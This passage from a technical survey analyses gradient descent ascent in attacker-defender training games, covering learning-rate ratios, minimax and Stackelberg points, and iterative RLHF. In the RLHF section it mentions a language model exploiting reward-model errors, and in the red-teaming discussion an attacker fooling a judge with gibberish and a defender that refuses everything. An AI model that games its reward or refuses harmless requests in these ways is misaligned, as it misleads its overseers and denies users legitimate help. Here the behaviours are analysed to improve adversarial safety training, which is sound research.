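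With very small steps, x changes at the rate −f_x and y at the rate τf_y. In a quadratic game these rates are linear in x and y, and their coefficients form the Jacobian, a 2-by-2 matrix with rows

(−f_xx, −f_xy) and (τf_xy, τf_yy).

Disturbances die out if both eigenvalues of this matrix have negative real parts. For a 2-by-2 matrix, that happens exactly when the trace (the sum of the two diagonal entries) is negative and the determinant is positive.

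| | Game A | Game B |
|---|---|---|
| Defender's row | (1, −2) | (−1, −1) |
| Attacker's row | (2τ, −τ/2) | (τ, τ/2) |
| Trace | 1 − τ/2 | τ/2 − 1 |
| Determinant | 7τ/2 | τ/2 |
| The origin is stable when | τ > 2 | τ < 2 |

At equal speeds, training leaves the local minimax point of game A and settles at the spurious fixed point of game B. At τ = 4, it settles at the local minimax point of game A and leaves the spurious fixed point of game B. The next table gives the distance from the origin after 1,000 simultaneous steps with η = 0.01, starting from a distance of 1 and ignoring the variation within each lap of the spiral.

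| | τ = 1 | τ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Game A | 14 | 0.013 |
| Game B | 0.08 | 160 |

Finite step sizes shift the threshold slightly. In game A with η = 0.01, simultaneous updates need τ above 2.15 and alternating updates need τ above 1.98.

### What holds each point in place

In game A, as in the earlier example −x² + 5xy − y², the defender gains by leaving the origin unless the attacker responds. The attacker's best reply to x is y = 4x, which turns the harm into 3.5x². At τ = 1 the attacker responds too slowly, so the defender gains by moving before the attacker has replied. Above τ = 2 the attacker responds soon enough to push the defender back.

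In game B, the defender's reply keeps the attacker at the origin. If the defender is frozen at x = 0, the harm is y²/4, so any move away from y = 0 increases it. But the defender's best reply to y is x = −y, which lowers the harm to −y²/4. If the defender learns fast enough, every new attack soon performs worse than the old one, and the attacker returns to y = 0. The origin is therefore a sensible outcome if the attacker leads and the defender follows. Jin and colleagues call this kind of point a local maximin.

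At deployment the order is reversed, because the defender is frozen and the attacker responds to it. Suppose y can range from −1 to 2. Training at equal speeds from a start near the origin still settles there, and the log records zero harm and vanishing gradients for both players. An attacker who studies the finished defender then plays y = 2 and does harm of 1. The defender would have been safest at x = −¼, where the worst attack does harm of about 0.53. Training with a faster attacker would leave the origin, but that alone would not bring the defender to −¼. At that point, as in the earlier cosine example, two attacks are equally good and training cannot settle.

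The same calculation covers every game with one parameter per player if f_xy² is greater than f_xx f_yy. If f_xy² is smaller, the determinant is negative and the point is unstable at every ratio.

| f_xx | f_yy | What the point is | GDA is stable there when |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | negative | Nash equilibrium | always |
| negative | negative | local minimax, not Nash | τ > f_xx/f_yy |
| positive | positive | local maximin, not Nash | τ < f_xx/f_yy |
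| negative | positive | both players at their worst | never |

The threshold depends on how sharply each player's payoff curves in its own parameter, not on how strongly the players interact. If the attacker's payoff is nearly flat around its best reply, f_yy is close to zero and the threshold is high. The earlier example f = −x² + 5xy − y² has f_xx = f_yy = −2, so its threshold is 1, and players that learn at equal speeds circle its local minimax point.

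With one parameter each, any point where GDA settles makes sense for at least one order of play. With more parameters it may make sense for neither. For τ = 1, Jin and colleagues give the example

f = (x₁² + 2x₁y₁ + y₁²/2) + (−x₂²/2 + 2x₂y₂ − y₂²).

The part in x₁ and y₁ is twice game B, so its origin is stable for τ below 2 and is an equilibrium only if the attacker moves first. The origin of the part in x₂ and y₂ is stable for τ above ½ and is an equilibrium only if the defender moves first. Players that learn at the same speed therefore settle at the origin of the combined game, although it is not an equilibrium under any single order of play. Fiez and Ratliff build a game that has a point of this kind and two local Nash equilibria. Training that starts near that point converges to it when the players learn at equal speeds, but moves away from it once τ exceeds 2.

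### Which points attract equal learners

Neural networks have far more parameters, but the same test applies to the larger Jacobian. *The Limit Points of (Optimistic) Gradient Descent in Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis and Panageas, 2018) analyses simultaneous GDA at equal speeds, assuming that f is twice differentiable, that its gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance, and that the step size is below 1/L.

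They prove that GDA is stable at every strict local Nash equilibrium if the steps are small enough. The interaction terms appear in the two players' rows with opposite signs, so they cancel when the Jacobian is averaged with its transpose. This leaves −f_xx and f_yy, which are both negative at a strict Nash point, so every eigenvalue of the Jacobian has a negative real part. Jin and colleagues extend the proof to every fixed learning-speed ratio τ by rescaling the coordinates so that the interaction terms cancel again. The ratio therefore never makes a strict local Nash equilibrium unstable, although it can change how fast the players approach it. The theorem doesn't cover the payoff xy because its equilibrium is not strict.

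Daskalakis and Panageas also prove that GDA started at random has zero probability of converging to an unstable point. Near such a point, the starting positions that lead to it lie on a lower-dimensional surface, which has zero volume. With a step size below 1/L, the update is locally invertible, so tracing that surface back through earlier steps always gives a set with zero volume.

GDA can also be stable at points that are not Nash equilibria. Daskalakis and Panageas give the example f = −x²/8 − y²/2 + 0.6xy, where GDA is stable at the origin even though x = 0 is the defender's worst choice when the attacker stays at y = 0. Under Jin and colleagues' later definitions, this origin is a strict local minimax point, since S = −0.25 + 0.36 = 0.11 is positive. It is a good place for a safety team to stop training, unlike the origin of game B.

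The optimistic update, which removes the circling in matching pennies, does not solve this problem. Daskalakis and Panageas prove that for step sizes below 1/(2L), every point that is stable under GDA is also stable under the optimistic version, and that some other points become stable too. Equal learners using optimism therefore still settle at the origin of game B. Which method reaches a local Nash equilibrium more often depends on the game. In a two-parameter test with 10,000 random starts, GDA reached the only local Nash equilibrium from 78 per cent of starts and a non-Nash point from 19 per cent. The optimistic version reached the Nash equilibrium from only 35 per cent and two non-Nash points from 55 per cent. In a ten-parameter test with a planted local Nash equilibrium, the optimistic version reached it from 87 per cent of starts and GDA from 79 per cent.

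### A method that accepts only Nash equilibria

*On Finding Local Nash Equilibria (and Only Local Nash Equilibria)* (Mazumdar, Jordan and Sastry, 2019) attributes the non-Nash resting points to the interaction terms. The paper splits the Jacobian into a symmetric part, which contains each player's own curvature, and an antisymmetric part, which contains the interaction. At a non-Nash point, the symmetric part alone would push at least one player away, so only the antisymmetric part can keep the pair there.

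Their example has the same form as game B, with f = x²/2 + xy + y²/20. They show that it traps consensus optimisation and the symplectic gradient adjustment, two methods designed to reduce oscillation. It also traps GDA with two learning speeds, but their proof makes the attacker the slow player. The defender settles at x = −y before the attacker moves noticeably, and y then shrinks at the rate 0.9y. Since f_xx = 1 and f_yy = 0.1, the threshold for this game is τ = 10, so an attacker more than ten times as fast as the defender would escape.

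Mazumdar and colleagues remove such points at any speed with local symplectic surgery, which adds a correction to the gradients that exactly cancels the antisymmetric part at a resting point. Stability then depends only on each player's own curvature, so the only stable resting points are strict local Nash equilibria. The eigenvalues there are real, so the players approach without spiralling. The proof assumes that f has three continuous derivatives and that no eigenvalue at a resting point has a zero real part.

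Calculating the correction exactly would require inverting the Jacobian, which is impossible for a large network. Mazumdar and colleagues instead train an auxiliary vector, on a faster timescale, to solve the corresponding least-squares problem. Each step then needs only Jacobian-vector products, which automatic differentiation can calculate with about as much compute as a few gradients. In a two-parameter test with three local Nash equilibria and one non-Nash attractor, plain GDA reached all four points, depending on where it started, while the new method reached only the three equilibria.

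This method is a poor fit for a defender that moves first at deployment. It makes the origin of game B unstable, as intended, but it also destabilizes the origin of game A, because the defender's own curvature there has the wrong sign. Game A has no Nash equilibrium, so the method has no point to converge to. Mazumdar and colleagues acknowledge that the method may diverge when a game has no local Nash equilibrium and that it can still enter a cycle away from any resting point.

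### From an infinite ratio to a finite one

Jin and colleagues prove that as the attacker's learning speed grows without bound relative to the defender's (τ → ∞), the stable points of GDA become exactly the strict local minimax points, except for some degenerate points where the attacker's payoff is flat to second order in some direction. Their analysis uses infinitely small steps.

This happens because the eigenvalues separate into two groups as τ grows. The slow group has one eigenvalue for each defender parameter, and these approach the eigenvalues of −S. The fast group has one for each attacker parameter, and these grow like τ times the eigenvalues of f_yy. Both groups have negative real parts exactly when S is positive and f_yy is negative, which is the condition for a strict local minimax point. In game A, the slow eigenvalue approaches −7 and the fast one falls roughly like −τ/2.

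No finite ratio works for every game. For any ratio R, Jin and colleagues construct the game f = −x² + 2xy/√R − y²/(2R), whose origin is a local minimax point. Here f_xx = −2 and f_yy = −1/R, so the threshold is 2R, twice the training ratio R. Their theorem would therefore suggest raising τ without limit during training, which progressively slows the defender.

Fiez and Ratliff show that a given game doesn't need an infinite ratio. They prove that, when neither S nor f_yy has a zero eigenvalue at a resting point, GDA is stable there for all τ above some finite τ* if and only if the point is a strict local minimax point. They also prove that a point that is stable at equal speeds but is not a strict local minimax point becomes unstable for all τ above some finite τ₀. If a game has finitely many strict local minimax points, any τ above the largest of their thresholds makes all of them stable.

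The proof uses the fact that the eigenvalues change continuously with τ, so a stable point can lose stability only when an eigenvalue reaches the imaginary axis. The assumptions rule out a zero eigenvalue, so this eigenvalue must belong to a conjugate pair that sums to zero. Fiez and Ratliff use a determinant equal to the product of all pairwise sums of eigenvalues, so it is zero whenever such a pair appears. This determinant is a polynomial in τ, and its largest positive root is τ*. If it has no positive root, the point is stable at every ratio. Games A and B each have only two eigenvalues, and their sum is the trace, so the sign of the trace was enough to find the threshold.

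The value of τ* is exact, but τ₀ is only an upper bound, and a spurious point may become unstable at a ratio well below it. With a suitable step size, the players converge to a stable point at an exponential rate if they start close enough to it. Fiez and Ratliff extend this local result to noisy gradients, if the step sizes shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite. They warn that the region from which the players converge could be arbitrarily small and that a ratio above τ* does not rule out cycles elsewhere.

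### When the attacker's payoff is concave

All these theorems describe what happens near a resting point. Guaranteeing progress from any starting position requires stronger assumptions about the attacker. *Two-Timescale Gradient Descent Ascent Algorithms for Nonconvex Minimax Optimization* (Lin, Jin and Jordan, 2024) assumes that f is concave in y and that the attacker's options form a convex, bounded set. It makes no convexity assumption about the defender.

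GDA with a much faster attacker provably finds a near-stationary point of φ(x), the harm the best possible attacker does to defender x. At such a point, small changes to the defender barely reduce its worst-case harm, although a very different defender may be much safer. The table gives upper bounds on the number of gradients needed to reduce the slope of φ to ε when f is smooth. If the payoff is concave but not strongly concave, φ can have kinks, so the bound applies to the slope of a smoothed version.

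| Attacker's payoff | Exact gradients | Noisy gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly concave | κ²/ε² | κ³/ε⁴ |
| Concave | 1/ε⁶ | 1/ε⁸ |

A strongly concave payoff curves downwards by at least μ in every direction. The condition number κ is the largest rate at which the gradient of f can change, divided by μ. The table leaves out constant factors. With noisy gradients, halving ε multiplies the bound by 16 in the strongly concave case and by 256 in the merely concave one. These bounds first appeared in a preliminary version, *On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems* (2019). The later paper simplifies the proofs and adds bounds for payoffs with kinks. These are of order 1/ε⁶ in the strongly concave case, ignoring logarithms, and 1/ε⁸ in the merely concave one.

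Earlier proofs required the attacker to stay close to its best reply at every step. Gradient descent ascent does not guarantee this, because the attacker takes only one step for each step of the defender. Lin and colleagues treat the attacker as solving a concave problem that changes slowly, because the defender moves little at each step. The attacker's shortfall from its best reply therefore stays small on average over the run, even if it is large at some steps.

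Because of this method of proof, the guarantee covers a defender drawn at random from the whole run, not the last one. *Non-Expansive Mappings in Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (2025) gives what it describes as the first last-iterate bound for plain two-timescale GDA with noisy gradients, but it requires a payoff that is convex for one player and strongly concave for the other. For nonconvex problems, its bound applies only to the smallest gradient reached so far in the run. A developer who ships the final checkpoint therefore gets no guarantee from either result, and a language-model attacker also does not satisfy the concavity assumption.

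Ha (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent is Suboptimal for Nonconvex-PŁ Min-Max Games*, replaces concavity with a weaker assumption, the Polyak-Łojasiewicz or PŁ inequality:

½‖f_y(x, y)‖² ≥ μ(φ(x) − f(x, y)).

The attacker's gradient must be steeper the further the attacker is from the best possible attack. Its payoff doesn't have to be concave, but every local optimum must be as good as the best possible attack, which is still a strong assumption for a language model.

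Under this assumption, all existing proofs for GDA used a ratio of order κ², which is 10,000 for a condition number of 100. Ha proves that a ratio of this order is necessary. With a ratio of smaller order, GDA can fail to find a near-stationary point of φ in some games of this class, even with exact gradients. A larger ratio only increases the number of steps required.

A much smaller ratio can be enough near an equilibrium. Ha reports that Li and colleagues proved in 2022 that a ratio of order κ is sufficient for local convergence when the attacker's payoff is strongly concave. The one-parameter threshold f_xx/f_yy fits this result because, in size, f_xx is at most the numerator of κ and f_yy is at least the denominator. The ratio of order κ² is larger because its guarantee holds from every starting point and for every game in the class.

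*Convergence of two-timescale gradient descent ascent dynamics* (An and Lu, 2025) studies how the learning-speed ratio affects convergence to Nash equilibria, including in a mean-field setting where each player is a distribution over parameter vectors. This kind of mixed strategy is impractical for large networks.

### Why the threshold is hard to find in a real run

The formula for τ* uses the second derivatives of f at the equilibrium, so a team would need to know where the equilibrium is before choosing the ratio that lets training reach it. Even then, Fiez and Ratliff's calculation requires the eigenvalues of a matrix whose number of rows is the product of the two parameter counts. For two models with a billion parameters each, that is 10¹⁸ rows. The theorem also excludes points where f_yy has a zero eigenvalue, meaning a direction in which f has no curvature. Large networks often have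 such directions, for example when scaling up one layer's weights and scaling down the next layer's leaves the output unchanged.

A team can't find the threshold by watching the loss either. In game A, the distance from the origin grows by about 6 per cent per lap at τ = 1.9 and shrinks by about 6 per cent per lap at τ = 2.1. Sampling noise could easily hide this difference in a language-model loop. Noisier rewards or longer turns also change how fast each player actually learns, so a team may not know whether its ratio is 1.9 or 2.1.

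A run can settle even when τ is below the threshold. In game B, the origin attracts the players exactly when τ is too low, and the log looks like that of a successful run. A team can check for this by freezing the defender and continuing to train the attacker from a slightly altered position. In game B, the harm then rises at once. This check detects an attacker that was not at a local best reply, but it does not test whether the defender could reduce its worst-case harm, which depends on S.

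### What a large ratio costs

The attacker's step size, τη, limits how far a team that doesn't know the threshold can raise τ to be safe. In game A, if x stays fixed, each attacker step multiplies the attacker's distance from the best reply by 1 − τη/2, so once τη exceeds 4 the attacker overshoots by more with each step. At high ratios, raising τ therefore requires lowering the defender's step size, η.

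| τ in game A | Largest stable η for simultaneous GDA |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.071 |
| 60 | 0.133 |
| 100 | 0.050 |
| 1,000 | 0.004 |

A higher ratio helps up to about τ = 60 because it damps the spiral and allows larger steps. Above that, the eigenvalues are real, so there is no spiral, and the limit on η falls roughly as 4/τ. The defender covers at most about 3 per cent of the remaining distance per step at τ = 1,000, and at most about 0.3 per cent at τ = 10,000.

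Ha's lower bound shows the same slowdown for the class of PŁ games as a whole. The proof includes a payoff with a long stretch of constant slope, which a defender taking tiny steps needs many steps to cross. Once the ratio exceeds the order of κ², the required number of steps grows in proportion to it. Noise adds further steps, because errors in the attacker's gradients reach the defender through the interaction between the two players. In total, GDA needs on the order of κ²/ε² + κ⁴σ²/ε⁴ steps, where σ² is the variance of the gradient estimates.

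Smoothed-AGDA, which pulls the defender towards a slowly moving average of its past positions, needs only about κ/ε² + κ²σ²/ε⁴. For κ = 100, this makes the first term 100 times smaller and the noise term 10,000 times smaller, ignoring constants and logarithms. Ha's lower bound applies to a fixed ratio with step sizes chosen in advance and never increased, so it doesn't rule out doing better with a ratio that adapts during training.

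Fiez and Ratliff describe a related problem in generative adversarial networks. If the discriminator learns too fast, its gradients can become too small for the generator to learn from. A defender could have the same problem against an attacker that succeeds every time. Every reply in a group would then receive the same reward, so subtracting the group's mean would leave zero for each reply and give the defender nothing to learn from.

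## When the two players' goals are not exact opposites

The argument for a fast attacker is that it makes training settle at local minimax points, but this depends on the game being zero-sum. When the goals only partly conflict, the same procedure can settle at a Nash equilibrium that is not a Stackelberg equilibrium, however fast the follower learns, as a standard example from economics shows.

### Two firms that choose quantities

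Two firms sell the same good and have no costs. Firm 1 makes q₁ units, firm 2 makes q₂, and the price is 12 − q₁ − q₂. The firms' profits are q₁(12 − q₁ − q₂) and q₂(12 − q₁ − q₂). Each firm's output lowers the other's price, but their goals are not opposites, because both can gain if both produce less.

The gradient of each firm's profit in its own quantity is

12 − 2q₁ − q₂ for firm 1 and 12 − q₁ − 2q₂ for firm 2.

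Both are zero only at q₁ = q₂ = 4, the Nash equilibrium, where the price is 4 and each firm earns 16.

If firm 1 commits to a quantity q₁ first, firm 2's best reply is to make 6 − q₁/2 units. Firm 1's profit is then q₁(6 − q₁/2), which peaks at q₁ = 6. In the resulting Stackelberg equilibrium, firm 2 makes 3 units, the price is 3, and the profits are 18 for firm 1 and 9 for firm 2.

In gradient play, each firm follows the gradient of its own profit, so learning can stop only where both gradients are zero. Making firm 2 learn τ times as fast as firm 1 rescales firm 2's gradient but does not change where it is zero, so (4, 4) is the only resting point for every τ > 0. It is always stable because the Jacobian, with rows (−2, −1) and (−τ, −2τ), has a negative trace, −2 − 2τ, and a positive determinant, 3τ.

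Even if the follower responds infinitely fast, gradient training does not settle at the Stackelberg quantities. If firm 2 always makes 6 − q₁/2, firm 1's gradient becomes 6 − 3q₁/2, which is still zero at q₁ = 4. At the Stackelberg quantities the gradient is −3, so firm 1 cuts its output and gives up its advantage.

Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2019), in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*, simulated a similar duopoly with noisy gradients. The price was 100 − q₁ − q₂, and the firms' unit costs were 5 and 2. Gradient play with equal step sizes reached the Nash quantities, 30.67 and 33.67. When the leader's update also accounted for the follower's response, the firms reached the Stackelberg quantities, 46 for the leader and 26 for the follower.

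### The term that a plain gradient leaves out

Firm 1's gradient shows how its profit changes if firm 2's output stays fixed. A leader also has to count the follower's response. Suppose the defender leads and minimises f(x, y), while the attacker follows and maximises a payoff of its own, g(x, y). The attacker's best reply r(x) satisfies g_y = 0, which gives r′ = −g_yy⁻¹ g_yx, as in the earlier derivation of S. By the chain rule, the leader's total derivative is

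d/dx f(x, r(x)) = f_x − g_xy g_yy⁻¹ f_y.

The second term is the effect of the follower's response. In the duopoly, when firm 1 makes one more unit, firm 2 makes half a unit less. Firm 2's cut raises the price by ½ on each of firm 1's q₁ units, so the term adds q₁/2 to firm 1's gradient. At (4, 4) it adds 2, so a leader would produce more. At (6, 3) it adds 3, which cancels the plain gradient of −3.

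In a zero-sum game g equals f, so f_y is zero at the attacker's best reply and the second term vanishes. The slope of the worst-case harm φ(x) is then f_x(x, r(x)), the gradient that GDA already uses. Economists call this the envelope theorem, and machine-learning researchers usually call it Danskin's theorem. The attacker's response still affects the curvature, S.

The theorem must be applied carefully when several attacks are equally good, because φ can then have a kink. *Assisting the Adversary to Improve GAN Training* (2020) notes that Danskin's assumptions guarantee only directional derivatives, whereas the envelope theorem assumes that φ has a gradient. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) used Danskin's theorem to argue that a step against the gradient at a worst-case attack always reduces the worst-case loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for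 Adversarial Training* (2023) shows that such a step can increase that loss, whatever the learning rate. In the earlier cosine game, for example, any step away from x = 0 strengthens one of the two best attacks.

### Supplying the term by implicit differentiation

Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2020), in *Implicit Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*, give the leader its total derivative and leave the follower with its ordinary gradient:

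x⁺ = x − η(f_x − g_xy g_yy⁻¹ f_y) and y⁺ = y + τη g_y.

This method, called implicit differentiation, finds the slope of the reply from the condition g_y = 0 without solving for the reply. In the duopoly, with small enough steps, the update reaches (6, 3) at every τ, even when the firms learn at equal speeds. Firm 1 leads because its gradient includes the response term.

The term also matters in zero-sum games, because during training the attacker is usually not yet at its best reply. For games A and B from the previous section, the defender's corrected gradients are 7x and −x, neither of which depends on y. The defender therefore approaches the local minimax point of game A and leaves the spurious fixed point of game B at every τ. Fiez and colleagues prove in general that the stable points of this update in zero-sum games are exactly the strict local minimax points. The eigenvalues at these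 points are real, so the players do not spiral. Convergence is guaranteed only when the players start close enough to such a point.

Outside zero-sum games, the guarantees are weaker. The update still converges to some Stackelberg equilibria if it starts nearby, but it can also converge to points that are not Stackelberg equilibria. Fiez and colleagues add that it can cycle.

For an attacker with a billion parameters, the matrix g_yy has 10¹⁸ entries, which is too large to store, but the update needs only the vector w that solves g_yy w = f_y. Fiez and colleagues find w with the conjugate gradient method, which multiplies the matrix by vectors without storing the matrix. They run at most five iterations each time, starting from the previous solution. On smaller problems the result matched the exact calculation to within numerical precision, and they used the method to train an image generator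 with millions of parameters. *Finding a Multiple Follower Stackelberg Equilibrium* (2025) calls the computation and memory needed for a naive implementation prohibitive in high-dimensional problems, and develops a method that uses only first derivatives.

The inverse does not exist if the follower's payoff has no curvature in some direction, as in f = xy. Fiez and colleagues avoid this by adding a constant λ to the size of the follower's curvature before inverting. This makes the calculation stable but weakens the response term. In the duopoly, the term shrinks from q₁/2 to q₁/(2 + λ), and firm 1 settles at about 5.1 units for λ = 1. As λ grows, firm 1's output falls back towards the Nash quantity of 4. A team that uses a large λ may therefore do the extra computation for a Stackelberg update and get something close to gradient play.

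### Supplying the term by unrolling

The leader can also simulate the follower's learning. In *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (Metz, Poole and colleagues, 2016), the generator leads and the discriminator follows. Before each generator update, the program simulates K learning steps of the discriminator. It then differentiates the generator's loss through all K steps, so the gradient includes how changing the generator would change the discriminator's learning.

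This differs from giving the follower K extra steps, which brings the follower closer to its best reply but leaves out the response term, because the leader still treats the result as fixed. In the duopoly, extra steps for firm 2 always lead back to (4, 4). The table shows where the firms settle if firm 1 instead unrolls K of firm 2's steps, each with step size 0.1.

| Steps unrolled (K) | Firm 1's quantity | Firm 2's quantity | Firm 1's profit |
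|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 1 | 4.29 | 3.86 | 16.5 |
| 5 | 5.16 | 3.42 | 17.6 |
| 10 | 5.69 | 3.15 | 17.95 |
| Infinitely many | 6 | 3 | 18 |

Unrolling one step gives the same resting point as LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), a method from multi-agent learning. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) derives LOLA from the implicit update by replacing the inverse matrix with the follower's learning rate. As the table shows, LOLA's resting point need not be a Nash or a Stackelberg equilibrium. Unrolling many steps gives the Good Shepherd method, according to *The Danger Of Arrogance* (2024). Each extra step adds computation and, with ordinary backpropagation, another intermediate copy of the follower to keep in memory. When the attacker is a language model, even a small K takes a lot of computation and memory.

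Metz and colleagues tested unrolling on images of three handwritten digits, which can form 1,000 combinations. A generator that keeps producing the same few images covers few of those combinations.

| Discriminator's size relative to the generator | K = 0 | K = 1 | K = 5 | K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 31 | 65 | 236 | 327 |
| One half | 628 | 524 | 732 | 817 |

Ten unrolling steps gave the best coverage in both cases, though a single step did not help with the larger discriminator. This game is zero-sum, so the response term would vanish if the discriminator were always at its best reply. Unrolling helps the generator because the discriminator never quite reaches its best reply during training.

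### Stackelberg gradients for language models

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, apply the idea to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF trains a reward model to predict which replies people prefer, and trains a language model to score well with it. The iterative version also retrains the reward model on the language model's new replies. The language model is the leader and the reward model is the follower. The language model is trained to get high scores and the reward model to give accurate ones, so their goals are not opposites.

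Standard training drops the response term, so the language model's updates don't account for how its replies will change the reward model. Gauthier and colleagues argue that the language model then exploits the reward model's errors, and that retraining the reward model on the resulting replies can reinforce those errors. Their exact correction requires an inverse matrix, which they replace with the identity matrix. After two further simplifications, the correction lowers the score of a reply that the reward model overrates and raises the score of one that it underrates.

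This was tested on Llama-3.2-1B over 500 iterations. In each iteration, the model wrote eight replies to a prompt and trained on the one with the highest score. A frozen copy of the model stood in for human judges. Another language model, acting as a blind judge, then compared the trained models' answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering.

| Comparison with standard training | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
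|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction that consults the stand-in judge | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Correction estimated from successive reward models | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

The correction in the top row has an advantage over standard training because it uses the judge's true preferences when choosing replies. The bottom row is therefore the fairer test of the response term. The gain there is small (p = 0.029, one-sided), and nearly half the comparisons were ties.

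An attacker-defender loop would also need to estimate g_xy from sampled text. *Efficient Morphology-Control Co-Design via Stackelberg Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) does this for robot design, using the identity behind the policy gradient. For an attacker that writes a prompt and a defender that replies, the same identity gives

g_xy = expected value of (attacker's reward × gradient in x of the reply's log-probability × gradient in y of the prompt's log-probability).

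The last two factors are vectors, and their outer product gives the matrix. Both factors vary from sample to sample, so the estimate is likely to be noisier than an ordinary policy gradient.

Other papers call their methods "Stackelberg" but leave out the response term. This is sound in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), where the leader maximises and the follower minimises the same payoff, so plain gradients with a faster follower are enough in principle. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) trains two copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B, with the follower learning 2.5 times as fast as the leader. A ratio like that can make the leader a true leader only if the two goals are exact opposites and the ratio exceeds the game's threshold. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes out the response term, then drops it and relies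 on the difference in learning speed.

*Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games* (2026) describes its target as a point where neither the leader nor the followers can improve given the other side's behaviour, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium. In the duopoly, (4, 4) meets this definition and the Stackelberg point (6, 3) does not.

### Why red-teaming rewards are often not opposed

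Fiez and colleagues observe that many adversarial training games are not zero-sum because designers add regularisers and heuristics to one player's objective. In red-teaming, an attacker rewarded only for harm may learn to fool the judge with gibberish, so a validity check limits its reward to readable attacks that pursue the intended goal. A defender rewarded only for safety can refuse everything, so it is also rewarded for helping with harmless requests. Either model may also earn a formatting reward for keeping its reasoning separate from its answer. AdvGame is non-zero-sum by design.

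The effect of an extra term depends on which player's parameters it contains. Suppose the defender minimises f(x, y) + d(x), where d is a penalty for being unhelpful on a fixed set of harmless prompts. Because d does not depend on the attacker's parameters y, adding it to the attacker's payoff would not change the attacker's gradient, so the game is equivalent to a zero-sum game. The response term is still zero at the attacker's best reply, and a defender that updates slowly enough can act as the leader.

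If instead the attacker maximises f(x, y) − c(y), where c is a penalty for unreadable prompts, plain gradient training makes the same updates as if the defender were minimising f − c, although the defender's actual loss is still f. At the attacker's best reply, f_y equals c_y, which is generally not zero, so the response term remains.

Some terms depend on both players' behavior but appear in only one player's reward. Examples are the defender's helpfulness on harmless prompts that the attacker writes, and the defender's KL penalty when the training loop computes it on replies to the attacker's prompts. A game with such terms generally has no equivalent zero-sum form.

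### What a slow defender optimises

Matching pennies shows how much this can matter. As before, attacks succeed 50 + 40xy per cent of the time, where x is positive when the defender guards mainly against encoded text and y is positive when the attacker mainly uses role-play. Suppose a readability check favours role-play, so the attacker maximises xy − ¼(y − 1)² while the defender minimises xy.

Plain gradient training leads to x = −½ and y = 0 at every τ. A defender that accounts for this attacker's reply, y = 1 + 2x, chooses x = −¼. But attackers after release do not have to pass the readability check, and the safest choice against them is x = 0.

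| Defender | Attack success in training | Worst attack success after release |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients, any τ (x = −½) | 50% | 70% |
| With the response term (x = −¼) | 45% | 60% |
| Safest against any attacker (x = 0) | 50% | 50% |

So a low learning rate makes the defender a leader only if the extra reward terms leave the game equivalent to a zero-sum one, or the defender's update includes the response term. Even then, the defender is prepared only for an attacker with the same reward as the training attacker. In this example, the response term removes half of the excess risk, and the other half comes from the readability check.

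## Games where training never settles

In matching pennies the players adjust their probabilities directly, whereas training a language model adjusts its weights, which determine the probabilities of its texts through a nonlinear function. *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras, 2019) studies games with this structure, which it calls hidden bilinear games. Each player's parameters pass through a smooth function, and the payoff is bilinear in the outputs. The paper is about image generators, but the expected harm in a single exchange between an attacker and a defender has the same form.

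### Circling behind a nonlinear map

Take the two-style game again, but let each probability come from one weight through the sigmoid function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The defender guards against encoded text with probability σ(x), and the attacker uses role-play with probability σ(y). Attacks then succeed 50 + 40 tanh(x/2) tanh(y/2) per cent of the time, so without the constants the payoff is

f(x, y) = tanh(x/2) tanh(y/2).

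The function f is neither convex in x nor concave in y, but the players still circle the equilibrium. With infinitely small steps, cosh x changes at the rate −f and cosh y at the rate f, so cosh x + cosh y stays constant. Since cosh is smallest at zero, (x, y) moves along a closed curve around the equilibrium.

Flokas and colleagues prove that training also cycles in any hidden game where each player has two options and the only equilibrium is mixed, however many parameters each player has. A player's gradient is the gradient of its own output multiplied by a number that depends on the opponent. The opponent can therefore change the player's speed and reverse its direction, but can't push it off the curve of steepest ascent through its starting point. Each player's output identifies its position on its curve, so the two outputs describe the whole system, and a conserved quantity such as cosh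 x + cosh y keeps them on a closed orbit.

As in plain matching pennies, the time averages of the two probabilities converge to the equilibrium. With more than two options, the paper proves Poincaré recurrence for sigmoid outputs. With simultaneous steps of finite size, the conserved quantity never decreases, so the players can't approach the equilibrium. The results for larger games require each option's probability to have separate parameters. A language model uses the same weights for all its texts, so the theorems don't prove that language models trained against each other would cycle.

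The orbits also require a "safe" start, meaning that each player's curve includes its equilibrium probability. Suppose the defender's curve reaches a local maximum where it guards against encoded text only 30 per cent of the time. The attacker then shifts to encoded text, the defender's probability of guarding against it rises to 30 per cent and stops, and 66 per cent of attacks succeed, compared with 50 per cent at the equilibrium. Flokas and colleagues construct games in which training reaches such an outcome from a set of starting points with positive volume.

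Unlike the origin of game B, this resting point can be a local Nash equilibrium. Training the attacker further against a frozen defender would not reveal the problem, because the attacker already cannot do better against that defender. The defender is stuck at a local optimum of its own network. The paper suggests that very large networks might avoid such local optima, since they often reach global optima in ordinary training.

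### Hidden games that do converge

In a later paper, *Solving Min-Max Optimization with Hidden Structure via Gradient Descent Ascent*, the same team (Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras, 2021) reaches a more favourable result. They assume that the payoff is either strictly convex in the defender's outputs or strictly concave in the attacker's. GDA with infinitely small steps then converges from every safe start to an equilibrium of the hidden game, not just a local one.

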